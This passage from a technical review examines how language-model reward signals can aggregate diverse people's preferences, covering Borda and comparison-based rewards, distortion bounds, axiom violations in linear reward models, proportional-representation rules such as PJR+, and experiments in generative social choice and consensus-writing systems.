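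### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the minority who need the grants. Including it has a higher average value, but a reward model that learns from comparisons will give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

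*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) gives an example with three agents weighted 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. The first agent values one response at 6 and its rival at 0, while the other two value the rival at 1 and the first response at 0. The weighted sum of values favours the first response by 1.5 to 0.75, but pairwise comparisons favour the rival because they limit how much a strong preference can count. Even if the first agent always chose its preferred response, that would be only 0.5 above an even chance, or about 0.125 after weighting. The other two agents choose the rival 73% of the time, which is 0.23 above an even chance, or 0.17 after applying their combined weight.

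Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparisons and averages rank answers in the same order if people's values vary around the average in the same way for every answer. Drafts on contested questions are unlikely to meet this condition, because some are much more divisive than others. In the example, ratings of W run from 1 to 10, whereas everyone gives Z a 5. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

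How bad can the loss be? The standard measure is distortion:

distortion = highest average value any policy could achieve ÷ average value of the chosen policy

Distortion is measured in the worst case over all sets of individual values that could have produced the observed comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that people might be getting half the value they could have had.

Halpern and colleagues report bounds that Gölz and colleagues proved in 2025 for voters whose values lie between 0 and 1. The bounds depend on η, which measures how reliably voters choose the answer they value more. For large η, standard reward learning without a KL penalty has a worst-case distortion of at least about η and at most some multiple of η². No rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. The guarantee gets worse as voters become more reliable because hesitation between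 answers they value almost equally carries information about how strongly they feel, and perfectly reliable voters never hesitate.

The rule that achieves the η/2 guarantee is the maximal lottery, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues connected to language models in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). It gives each answer a probability such that no other set of probabilities would win more than half of the comparisons against it. This is useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40 people rank three new drafts in the order D, E, F; 35 rank them E, F, D; and 25 rank them F, D, E. D beats E by 65 to 35, E beats F by 75 to 25, and F beats D by 60 to 40. There is no Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery gives D a probability of 50%, E 20% and F 30%.

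When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery selects it with certainty. The lottery has the best worst-case guarantee about average satisfaction, but on the military service ratings it would give every user W, the one-sided answer. W's average satisfaction is only slightly lower than X's (6.4 against 6.8), but the example shows that a distortion guarantee has little to do with representing minorities.

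A developer who rewards drafts by their win rate within each batch could end up with something close to a maximal lottery by accident. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that aims at this outcome, rewards the model for answers that beat its other answers. A within-batch win rate does nearly the same, because all the drafts in a batch come from the model. At first, X has the highest win rate. As training makes Y and Z rarer, X is compared with W more often, and loses. Once W and X together make up more than three quarters of the drafts, W scores higher than X, and further training favours W. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may stop this shift before it is complete. Comparing new drafts with a fixed set of answers written before training is a more dependable fix, because X would keep its lead against them.

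### Unanimous preferences that a reward model can reverse

The Borda result assumes that training can set each answer's score freely. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so adjusting one answer's score also moves others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a simple version in which a list of numbers describes each answer and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. They tested standard training against two axioms, or basic requirements for a voting rule:

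- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to express it, the scores reproduce that ranking.

Standard training can violate both axioms, even when it has every voter's complete ranking. The Pareto failure is more surprising, because every standard voting method satisfies that axiom when it can rank the answers freely.

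Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with one voter and three answers, each described by two features. With numbers filled in, the answers are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The voter puts a weight of 0.1 on the first feature and 1 on the second, and so values a at 0.1, c at 0.009 and b at 0. Training must choose two weights whose squares add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which is far from the other answers on the first feature, so the training loss is lowest when nearly all the weight goes on that feature. The learned weights are therefore close to (1, 0), which gives c a score of about −0.01 and ranks it below b, although the only voter prefers c.

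With one voter, the limit on the weights is artificial, but disagreement among several voters creates a similar limit. Large weights push the reward model's predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1 on every comparison, and the penalty is heavy when many voters disagree with such a prediction.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models can still violate Pareto optimality, including when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network of fixed width with bounded parameters. They had more success by changing the data. Under suitable assumptions, linear reward models satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between the compared answers have equal length and point evenly in all directions, although pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Differences between real answers aren't spread this evenly, so the practical lesson is probably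 to include a wide variety of comparisons and avoid letting one kind dominate.

Hollender and Kraiczy think of the voters mainly as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and point out that agreement becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. A panel of hundreds will seldom all prefer one serious answer to another, but they may well all agree that an answer with some content is better than an empty one, as with Y and Z. A representativeness reward that ranked the empty answer higher would teach the model to be vague.

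Pairwise majority consistency seems much less desirable for a representativeness reward. Since 60 of the 100 people rank the drafts W, X, Y, Z, that ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the axiom requires the reward to rank the drafts the same way. The other 40 people would have no influence. Borda's violation of the axiom is therefore arguably an advantage.

For developers who want both axioms, Ge and colleagues designed a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It considers only rankings that the reward model can express and that respect every unanimous preference. It gives first place to the eligible answer with the highest Copeland score, then fills each later place the same way. A computer can do this efficiently. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm for linear reward models. On both synthetic and real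 preference data, it produced fewer violations of the two axioms than standard training did.

A simpler approach would be to add a penalty to the training loss whenever the reward model reverses a unanimous preference. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of methods that build voting principles into trainable systems, An and Du (2026) caution that such soft constraints may fail silently. A developer who uses one should check the finished reward model on pairs where the panel was unanimous.

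### Voters who can answer any question

Most of this theory assumes that feedback is scarce. Human annotators each label a few pairs of answers, and the training data often don't show who labelled what. A simulated person can rate all eight drafts, rank them, compare every pair and repeat the process. This removes only some of the problems.

The developer is no longer limited by the Borda result and can compute whichever score seems best directly from the ballots. The Pareto failures also disappear if the panel scores every sampled draft and the training algorithm uses those scores unchanged. If every voter prefers Y to Z, Y has a higher mean score and a higher win rate.

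Both problems can return if the developer saves money by training a reward model on the panel's votes and using it to score later drafts. It then matters whether the panel gives ratings or comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained by least-squares regression on ratings converges to the average rating. In the linear setting, if each voter's ratings are a weighted sum of the features and all voters rate the same varied set of answers, the regression recovers the average of the voters' weights. This average can't reverse a preference that every voter shares, so a developer who can ask for ratings has good reason to train the reward model on them.

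The limits on recovering averages come from having only comparisons, and a little more information eases them considerably. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of voters and how common each type is, and the developer can then optimise any welfare function. A full set of ratings provides even more information.

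All this assumes that different people's ratings are comparable, and asking more questions won't show whether they are. In the example, the opponents' ratings run from 5 to 10 and the supporters' from 1 to 8. The opponents may mind bad answers less, or they may just rate generously. A common correction stretches each person's ratings so that their least favourite answer gets 0 and their favourite gets 10. This makes the means 6.0 for W, 5.5 for X, 4.8 for Y and 2.3 for Z. The winner changes from X to W because stretching doubles the gaps between the opponents' ratings, which makes their preference for W look stronger.

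Neither version is obviously right. Rankings avoid the question by ignoring strength of feeling, which is itself a substantial assumption. The developer could at least compute both sets of means and be more cautious about questions where the two sets disagree.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda rule. For example, if the 60 opponents claimed to rank the drafts W, Z, Y, X, then X would drop from 220 points to 100, Z would rise to 170, and W would win with 180. A simulated person has nothing to gain from misreporting, but whoever writes the profiles or the ballot instructions might.

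A panel also shows how much people disagree about an answer, which a single score does not. Siththaranjan and colleagues had to infer this disagreement from comparisons, using a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. They tried it on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving, a standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. This dropped to 13% with a version of their model that scored each reply near the bottom of its estimated range, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

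A representativeness reward could borrow this idea and score each answer by a low percentile of its ratings. This would be more demanding than the mean but wouldn't give one eccentric voter a veto. But the percentile has to be low enough to capture the ratings of the groups the developer wants to protect. In the example, Y wins at the 5th percentile because one voter in ten gives X a 2, while X wins at the 20th percentile because the low ratings from people who want civilian service no longer count.

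### Cost and sampling noise

Each simulated vote takes little compute, but training uses a lot of them. Each judgment is a call to a language model that reads a profile, a question and at least one answer. With 1,000 prompts, 8 answers to each and 300 voters, judging every answer separately takes 2.4 million judgments per pass through the prompts. Comparing every pair of answers would take 8.4 million, since eight answers form 28 pairs.

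A simulated person could rate all eight answers in one call, which reduces the total to 300,000. The order of the answers might then affect the ratings, so the developer should shuffle it. Another way to save money is to predict the votes. Kraiczy and colleagues' theory assumes that person i's value for response o to prompt p has the form

rᵢ(p, o) = φᵢ(p) · ψ(o)

where φᵢ(p) is a list of numbers describing what the person wants from an answer to this prompt, ψ(o) is a list describing the response, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. If a predictor of this form worked well, the developer would need 300,000 descriptions of people and 8,000 of answers, and the 2.4 million votes would then be simple arithmetic. Any error in the predictor would go straight into the reward.

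Using fewer voters saves money as well, at the price of more noise. For an approval share p and n independent voters, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 60% approval, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points with 300 voters and 15.5 with ten. It depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the country. This calculation assumes that the voters' errors are independent, but simulated people who run on the same language model may well share some of its mistakes.

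The noise affects some comparisons far more than others. If the developer draws voters at random from a large population split 60/30/10, W's mean rating will exceed X's about 6% of the time with a panel of 300 and about 40% of the time with a panel of ten. One voter is enough to establish that Y beats Z, since everyone agrees on that.

Noise in a mean rating or a win rate does little harm over a long training run, because errors on different questions tend to cancel. Errors don't cancel in this way under rules based on majorities or on the worst-off group. In a panel of ten, an answer that 60% of the population prefers loses the head-to-head vote 17% of the time and ties another 20%. About 35% of such panels include nobody who wants civilian service, and choosing by the lowest group rating then usually selects X instead of Y. The developer can prevent such omissions by reserving places for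 each group, if the groups are known in advance.

The best panel size therefore depends on the rule. The same 2.4 million judgments could cover 1,000 prompts with 300 voters each or 30,000 prompts with ten voters each. For the mean rating or the Borda rule, the wider range of prompts probably helps more than the extra precision of larger panels. For Nash welfare, the lowest group rating or a low percentile, panels of ten are too small to measure what the rule is supposed to protect.

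## How can a reward protect groups in proportion to their size?

A rule that picks one winning answer can leave a large minority unrepresented. On the military service question, the one-sided answer W gets the most first-place rankings and wins the head-to-head votes, although 40 of the 100 simulated people rate it 1 out of 10. Picking more winners the same way doesn't help, because if the 100 people chose ten replies by ten separate majority votes, the 60 opponents of military service would decide all ten.

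Proportional rules prevent one group from filling every place by limiting each group's influence. Once a group has secured its share of the places, it has no say over the rest, which go to other groups. Kraiczy and colleagues use such a rule to pick the slate from which a SAGE model would write its answer. Turning the rule into a training reward takes a further step, because their guarantee covers the slate but not the finished text.

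### What a group can demand

The standard is called reward PJR+, where PJR stands for proportional justified representation. It lets a group object to a slate by pointing to a reply that the slate leaves out.

Take n simulated people and k places. Any n/k people who agree deserve one place, and ℓ times as many deserve ℓ places. A slate Y meets the standard on question p if, for every whole number ℓ from 1 to k, every reply c outside the slate and every group S of at least ℓn/k people,

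at least ℓ replies o in Y satisfy max{rᵢ(p, o) : i in S} ≥ min{rᵢ(p, c) : i in S}

Here rᵢ(p, o) is again the value that person i places on reply o. The left-hand side is the highest value that any group member places on a selected reply, and the right-hand side is the lowest value that any group member places on the omitted reply.

Suppose there are 1,000 simulated people and a slate with ten places, so every 100 people deserve one place. If 200 people all value a reply about the cost of conscription at 0.8 or more, and the slate omits it, then the slate must contain at least two replies that someone in the group values at 0.8 or more.

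The standard is stronger than the word "someone" suggests, because it applies to every possible group, including the people who remain once the contented ones leave. If 100 people valued the same omitted reply at 0.8 and none of them had anything that good on the slate, those 100 could object by themselves. A slate that meets the standard can therefore leave at most 99 such people without a reply they value that highly.

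Nobody has to define the groups in advance. People who oppose conscription because of its cost count as a group because they value the same reply, whatever their age or party. Young people get no protection as a group unless they agree with each other. A developer who wants every age group represented on the slate needs a separate rule.

*Check, Please* (He, Vollen and Elkind, 2026) explains where the "plus" comes from. Under ordinary PJR, a group can claim ℓ places only if its members agree on at least ℓ candidates. In 2023, Brill and Peters strengthened PJR so that agreement on a single omitted candidate is enough. An objection then consists of one reply and one group, so objections are easier to search for.

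### Selecting the slate with budgets

Kraiczy and colleagues' selection algorithm, the Reward Expanding Approvals Rule, always produces a slate that meets the standard. It works like a group purchase:

1. Give each of the n people a budget of 1, and set the price of a place at n/k.
2. Start with a high approval threshold and lower it gradually. A person approves a reply if they value it at or above the current threshold.
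3. As soon as the approvers of an unselected reply have n/k left between them, add that reply to the slate and charge them n/k in total.
4. Stop when the slate has k replies.

With 100 people and five places, filling each place uses up 20 votes. The 60 opponents of military service can fill three places. The 30 supporters can fill one, which leaves them with 10 votes, and the ten people who want civilian service also have 10. Neither group can fill the last place alone, so the approval threshold keeps falling until both approve the same reply, such as the earlier proposal that everyone serve a year, military or civilian. Their combined 20 votes then fill the last place with that reply.

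To prove that this meets the standard, suppose that ℓn/k people all value an omitted reply at t or more. By the time the threshold reaches t, they all approve it, so the rule would have added it if they had n/k left between them. So they must have spent more than (ℓ − 1)n/k. Since no reply costs more than n/k, they helped pay for at least ℓ replies, each valued at t or more by a group member who helped pay for it. If the slate fills before the threshold reaches t, the group has already spent its whole budget, and the same conclusion follows.

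### Measuring agreement as distance

Applying this rule requires knowing how much each person values each reply. Kraiczy and colleagues calculate these values from the distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Ordinary embeddings tend to place "conscription is a duty" near "conscription is not a duty", because the subject and most of the words match. Viewpoint embeddings aim to place texts close together when the same people would agree with them. For their experiments, Kraiczy and colleagues used an existing model that Blair and colleagues had trained on several sets of human preference data.

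Kraiczy and colleagues calculate how much a person values a reply as φᵢ(p) · ψ(o), the dot product of a vector for the person's view and a vector for the reply. Both vectors have length 1, so the value is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the reply matches the person's view exactly, 0.94 when the two are 20° apart, and 0 when they are at a right angle.

Reward PJR+ then becomes a condition on distances, called metric PJR+ or mPJR+. For every large enough group and every omitted reply, at least ℓ selected replies must each be as close to some member of the group as the omitted reply is to the group member farthest from it. The selection rule now grows a ball around each reply, instead of lowering a threshold, until the people inside have enough combined budget to select it.

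The distance version of the rule is easy to compare with k-means, a standard method that sorts points into k clusters by placing k centres to minimise the squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Kraiczy and colleagues give an example with six people and three places. Four people share the same view, at (0, 0), and the other two are at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The four are two thirds of the population, so they deserve two of the three places. K-means gives them only one because it rewards covering different positions, even when few people hold them. One centre at each of the three points already reduces the total distance to zero, so a second centre at (0, 0) would improve nothing.

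In the same example, the budget rule surprisingly gives all three places to the majority's view. Each place costs 2, so the four people in the majority buy two places immediately and have nothing left. The other two people can afford one place between them, but they disagree. Each is 1 away from the majority's view and about 1.4 away from the other's, so the first reply to come within reach of both is another one expressing the majority's view.

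This slate meets the standard, and so would a slate with two of the majority's replies and one from a dissenter. PJR+ sets a minimum level of representation for large groups that agree, but no maximum. Ensuring variety in the slate would take a separate requirement.

K-means can fail in the opposite direction if its clusters must be equal in size. In another of Kraiczy and colleagues' examples, three of nine people agree exactly, and the other six form three pairs some distance away. If three replies are selected, the group of three deserves one. Balanced k-means instead splits the group, putting one member in a cluster with each pair. It then selects a reply from each pair and none from the group of three.

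### How many people to simulate

The target population may have millions of members, so the simulated population has to be a sample. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a random sample of the following size is enough, where n_H is the number of real people and ln is the natural logarithm:

n = (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2k · n_H / δ)

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, a slate that meets the standard for the sample approximately meets it for the whole population, where a group needs an extra share ε to be protected. A group would normally deserve one place in ten if it made up a tenth of the population, but the theorem's guarantee applies only if the group's share is at least 0.1 + ε.

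Kraiczy and colleagues give an example with a population of 8 billion, ten places, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, and report a sample of roughly 9,000. Their formula gives about 16,000. A sample of 9,000 corresponds to ε = 0.04, which would protect groups of at least 14% of the population instead of 13%. The error doesn't affect the main point that the sample size barely depends on the population size. At ε = 0.04, a country of 340 million would still need a sample of about 8,000.

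Smaller samples give much weaker protection. With 1,000 simulated people representing that country, ε is about 0.11, so a group must make up about 21% of the population before the theorem guarantees it one place in ten. The formula allows for the worst case, and a typical sample would do better.

The theorem also allows the slate to match a group's views less closely. If everyone in a group is within 20° of some reply, the theorem only guarantees them selected replies within four times that angle. A reply is worth 0.94 at 20° but 0.17 at 80°. If the starting angle is 45° or more, the guarantee is empty, because every reply is within 180°. A related theorem triples the straight-line distance instead, which gives a value of about 0.46 in the 20° example. The sample size it requires depends on the number of dimensions in the embedding and not on the population, but the theorem doesn't specify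 the constant needed to calculate it.

### Choosing people before asking them

The router selects ten people before querying them, which saves time and money. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that it selects the same ten as it would after querying everyone, if it has each person's true preferences and every simulated person gives the reply that the real person would value most.

Real simulations fall short of this by the fidelity gap, which the theory measures as an angle, α. The router also has to predict each simulated person's reply before hearing it, so its prediction has a further error, η. Suppose that everyone in a large group is within an angle β of some omitted reply. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that the group still gets its number of replies, each within the following angle of someone in the group:

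β + 2α + 4η

The terms add up in two steps. The router has access only to predictions, so it compares the predicted position of a group member with the predicted position of the omitted reply. Getting from one to the other involves the original angle β, the group member's fidelity gap α and a prediction error η at each end, for a total of β + α + 2η. The rule finds enough selected people whose predicted positions are this close to the group. Going from predictions back to a real person and an actual reply adds another α + 2η.

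| β | Fidelity gap α | Prediction error η | Guaranteed angle | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0° | 0° | 20° | 0.94 |
| 20° | 10° | 0° | 40° | 0.77 |
| 20° | 0° | 5° | 40° | 0.77 |
| 20° | 10° | 5° | 60° | 0.50 |
| 20° | 20° | 10° | 100° | −0.17 |

Modest errors therefore weaken the guarantee a lot. With a gap of 10° and a prediction error of 5°, the guaranteed value falls from 0.94 to 0.50. Doubling both angles makes the guaranteed value negative, so the bound no longer rules out a slate the group dislikes.

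Both α and η are maximums over the whole simulated population. One badly simulated person in 1,000 can make α large even if the other 999 are excellent, so the bound is probably much too pessimistic for most groups. Its practical use is in deciding where to direct effort. Prediction error weakens the bound twice as much as an equal fidelity gap, but a developer can eliminate it during training by querying every simulated person. The fidelity gap would remain, and measuring it requires knowing what the real people want.

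### What the routing experiments found

Kraiczy and colleagues tested their router on two simulated populations, the 310 Remesh participants and a set of Reddit users who give personal advice. The Remesh discussion had only four questions, so they used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 1,000 more on ten related topics. The Reddit data contained 992 posts and 4,567 users. For every slate size from three to ten, the researchers counted how often the slate met mPJR+ on test questions.

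The router met the proportionality criterion more often than k-means on the same predictions or random selection did, at every slate size and on both datasets. Querying everyone before selecting always meets the criterion, as the theory guarantees. The methods that don't query everyone all did worse as slates grew. Kraiczy and colleagues suggest this is because larger slates must represent smaller groups, which are more sensitive to prediction errors.

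These tests compare slates only with the simulated population, so they can't detect poor simulation. The Reddit simulator, for example, missed 87% of the cases in which the real user had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and a slate can represent that distorted population perfectly. The same embedding model supplied both the predictor's training targets and the distances for the final check, so the check won't detect the mistake if the model places two opposed views too close together.

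The Remesh questions may also have been unusually easy, because the researchers asked Claude for topics on which a person's views would be predictable from their answers to the original four questions. A general assistant would face many questions whose answers are hard to predict from a person's profile.

The standard allows a slate to leave out a minority too small to claim a place, as happened with one of the Remesh questions. The question was whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors, even at some cost to returns. About 80% of the simulated people leaned towards yes. A group needs 25% to claim one of the four places, so the opponents had no claim. The router's slate contained four supportive replies, all with much the same caveat about the fund's finances.

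K-means selected three supportive replies and one opposed. This slate failed the test, even though it looks closer to an 80/20 split. The supporters were due three places and got three, so the failure must have come from how close those replies were to the densest part of the group. An answer written from the router's slate could easily imply that nobody disagreed.

The results were reversed on whether students should be allowed to set up protest encampments. The router selected two replies against allowing them, one in favour and one that called the issue a grey area, while k-means selected four replies against and failed.

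The number of places, k, therefore matters as much as the rule. With four places, a group that makes up a fifth of the population can go unrepresented. With ten, every group that makes up at least a tenth is entitled to representation, but the router meets that standard less often. Kraiczy and colleagues leave the choice of k to the application. For contested questions, a developer could choose k based on the smallest group that the answer must not ignore.

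### Writing new statements for each group

The router can only select replies that simulated people would give. In generative social choice, a language model writes new statements that might suit a group better than anything its members said. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that looks for a statement and a group of n/k people such that the lowest rating anyone in the group gives the statement is as high as possible. The process adds this statement to the slate, sets those people aside, and repeats the search with everyone else.

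Balanced justified representation assigns each of n people to one of the k statements in a slate, with about n/k people per statement. A slate fails if n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below it. Simpler standards allow a slate of three statements to give only one place to a view shared by two thirds of people, because each of them has a statement they approve. Under balanced assignment, that statement can represent only one third of the population, so the other half of the bloc can object. Reward PJR+ also rejects this slate, since the bloc deserves two places.

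Fish and colleagues tested the slates on real people, so their evidence is stronger in this respect than that from the routing experiments. In their 2023 pilot, 100 US residents gave their views on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users, and the process condensed these views into a slate of five statements. Of another 100 residents, 75 said that a statement on the slate captured their view "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

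A later version of Fish, Gölz and colleagues' *Generative Social Choice* reports an August 2024 pilot on abortion policy. The researchers again recruited 100 people to supply opinions and 100 others to judge the results. They also asked GPT-4o to write a rival slate of five statements directly from everyone's answers. They assigned 20 judges to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100 judges, 84 said that their statement from the proportional slate represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 78 for the rival slate.

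This is a modest gain for a much more complex method, and a single prompt to GPT-4o did surprisingly well. The difference in objections was larger. For each slate, Fish and colleagues looked for the largest group whose members would all rate the same statement from the other slate higher than any of them rated their own. That group had five people for the proportional slate and nine for the other. A valid objection needs 20 people, so neither slate failed, but they considered only the other slate's five statements as alternatives.

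The researchers also noticed that GPT-4o was bad at finding like-minded groups among many people but good at writing a statement for a group it was given, so they used a clustering method to find the groups. A SAGE model might likewise do better at the synthesis stage if it received the replies already sorted by view.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel to *Generative Social Choice*, gives each person an equal share of the slate's word limit. If the limit is 160 words and there are 80 people, each person controls two words. A group can claim a statement if its members together control at least as many words as the statement contains, so the number of statements no longer has to be fixed in advance. Under this standard, if 90% of people share an opinion, statements of that opinion should fill 90% of the slate.

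The guarantee also allows for mistakes by the language model. If the model's predictions of people's ratings are off by up to one point and it makes no other mistake, a group can object only if an alternative beats the statements assigned to the group by more than two points. If the model's statements attract only 80% of the supporters that the best statement would, a group must be 25% larger than usual for the guarantee to protect it.

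Boehmer and colleagues tested this on three sets of drug reviews and one discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Across the four cases, between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements they checked gave some group a valid objection to their slates, compared with 13% to 68% for the baselines. GPT-4o wrote the statements and, with a different prompt, supplied the ratings, so no people judged the slates.

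Each slate took 31 to 65 minutes to produce, for populations of only 41 to 80 people. This would be too slow for live answers, and even less practical in a training loop that samples several answers to each of thousands of questions. Kraiczy and colleagues say they chose a different approach because this one needs many model calls.

### From the slate to the finished answer

These guarantees don't cover what a model does with the slate. A model could receive six replies against military service, three in favour and one for civilian service, and still write W. The following is an inference about how Kraiczy and colleagues' methods, and especially Boehmer and colleagues' word budgets, could extend to a reward for the final text.

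If a 200-word answer represents 100 simulated people, each person controls two words, so a 20-word passage uses ten people's share. To check the answer, we divide it into passages, assign people to passages in proportion to length, and look for the largest group whose members would all prefer the same new 20-word passage to the ones they were assigned. The complaint score is the size of that group divided by ten. A score of 1 or more means the group has a valid objection.

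Boehmer and colleagues use essentially this ratio to grade whole slates in their simulations. The new steps are applying it to parts of a single answer and training on it.

In this example, a passage satisfies a person if and only if it argues for that person's view. The table adds a draft that gives the three views equal space. The last column leaves out the assignment and shows only whether each person has a passage that satisfies them somewhere in the answer. This corresponds to a weaker standard that Boehmer and colleagues also define.

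| Answer | Complaint score, counting words | Complaint score, ignoring words |
|---|---|---|
| W (against only) | 3 | 3 |
| X (for and against equally) | 1 | 1 |
| Y (all three, in proportion) | 0 | 0 |
| Equal thirds | 2.7 | 0 |
| Z (says only that people disagree) | 6 | 6 |

In W, the 30 supporters have no passage of their own, and an objection needs only ten people. In X, the ten people who want civilian service can object, and so can ten of the 60 opponents, because 100 words can represent only 50 people. Z does worst, since all 60 opponents would prefer almost anything that expressed their view.

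If we used the negative of this score as the reward and sampled drafts W, X, Y and Z, the average reward would be −2.5, so the update would encourage X and Y, slightly discourage W and strongly discourage Z. A reward based on the least satisfied group's rating encouraged Z.

Equal thirds scores differently in the two columns. If words count, it is nearly as bad as W, because the opponents get far less space than their numbers justify. Boehmer and colleagues would agree, since they regard equal space for unequal groups as highly misleading. But their slates contain only statements and don't show how many people hold each one. An answer can give those figures, so the score that ignores words fits better with the earlier suggestion to check them separately.

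A reward that needs less computation would compare the answer with the slate instead of the wider population. It would find the passage that conveys each selected reply and measure the angle between the two embeddings. If every angle is at most σ, the published bound grows to β + 2α + 4η + σ. In the earlier example, a σ of 10° would reduce the guaranteed value from 0.50 to 0.34. This extension follows from the same geometry but isn't in Kraiczy and colleagues' paper.

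This approach has two problems. A good answer will often merge six similar replies into one passage, so it has to convey the count another way, such as by stating it. The reward also can't detect a group that the router missed, and neither could a vote limited to the people on the slate.

If the developer also wants to reward the router, the obvious score is whether its slate meets mPJR+. This is slow to check because the method Kraiczy and colleagues used, which comes from He and colleagues, takes twice as long with each extra place on the slate. For Reddit, they checked a subset of 300 users to keep the time manageable. He and colleagues also propose a faster test that considers only the people closest to each omitted reply. A slate that passes it meets the full standard to within a factor of three in distance. A pass-or-fail result would still be a crude reward, since it treats a slate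 that narrowly fails the same as one that ignores half the population. The size of the largest objecting group would give the training algorithm more information.

All these scores depend on what is in the pool of alternatives. If nobody in the simulated population objects to conscription on religious grounds, no score will penalise an answer for omitting that objection. For high-stakes uses of their process, Fish and colleagues recommend letting participants vote on each other's statements as well as on the slate, and adopting the slate only if none of those statements gives a group a valid objection. A developer could do something similar by collecting real people's replies to a sample of training questions and adding them to the pool.

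## What have systems trained on predicted approval shown?

The earliest close precedent for a representativeness reward is a system that helps small groups agree. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, to read several people's opinions and write a statement they might all endorse. Their data came from 3,211 people in the UK, mostly in groups of four or five. Participants wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit, then rated candidate statements from 1 to 7 for agreement and, separately, for quality.

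### Choosing statements by predicted approval

A reward model was trained on the agreement ratings. Given a question, one person's written opinion and a statement, it estimates how much that person would agree with the statement. Running it once for each group member gives a full set of predicted votes for a group of real people.

To combine the votes, Bakker and colleagues used a family of welfare functions with one adjustable setting, α:

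W = (average of uᵢ^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

Here uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement. Setting α to 0 gives the mean. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes Nash welfare, and as α grows without limit, it becomes the score of the least satisfied person. On the earlier military service ratings, the two-sided answer X scores higher than the proportional answer Y at α = 0 (6.8 to 6.5), but lower at α = 2 (5.8 to 6.4).

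They then fine-tuned the language model on statements that participants had rated highly for quality, rather than training it to maximise W. They deliberately ignored agreement at this stage so that the model would keep producing a variety of stances. Predicted approval mainly matters later, when the model has written 16 candidate statements and the system returns the one with the highest predicted welfare. The same scores also helped to decide which statements participants saw during data collection. The paper cites evidence that this kind of selection can do as well as reinforcement learning, or better. However, the system has to write and score 16 drafts for every answer.

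People preferred the system's statements to those from prompted versions of Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. They also preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time, or 59.5% on topics unlike those in the training data. However, the other members had been giving their own views rather than looking for agreement.

Selecting statements by predicted approval seems to account for only a modest part of the gain in participants' agreement. In a regression on agreement, fine-tuning on high-quality statements had a coefficient of 0.40 relative to prompting with examples. Selecting by predicted approval added another 0.12, which is statistically significant. Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people preferred the statements, which also received more top marks for quality.

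The Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) adds a round of criticism. Participants write opinions, then read and criticise a draft consensus statement, which the model revises. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes this process and reports that people preferred the machine's statements to several strong alternatives, including statements by human mediators. Beating a mediator's statement is a harder test than beating a group member's opinion, because a mediator is also trying to write something everyone can accept.

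### Did the voting rule matter?

In a separate evaluation, Bakker and colleagues compared welfare functions for choosing among the candidates. They found no reliable difference in the group's average agreement or in the agreement of its least satisfied member.

This result suggests that the choice of voting rule matters less than some might expect, probably because all the candidates came from one model that had already learned to write agreeable statements. The rules disagreed in the military service example because W, X and Y are very different answers. If all 16 drafts resemble X, every rule will return something like X.

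Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, found that the rule could change the outcome when the candidates differed by design. The proposed pipeline gives each person a reward function that is a weighted combination of a few shared ones:

Rₙ = wₙ · V

V is the list of shared functions and wₙ holds person n's weights. Adding a voter only requires estimating a short list of weights. At answer time, a jury of these personal reward models ranks the candidate answers and a voting rule picks the winner.

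In the demonstration, the shared functions are six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The jurors are entirely invented; Freedman specified by hand how much people in the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries would value each concern, then drew 200 juries of 30 for each condition. Each jury voted by plurality, Borda, Copeland and instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes.

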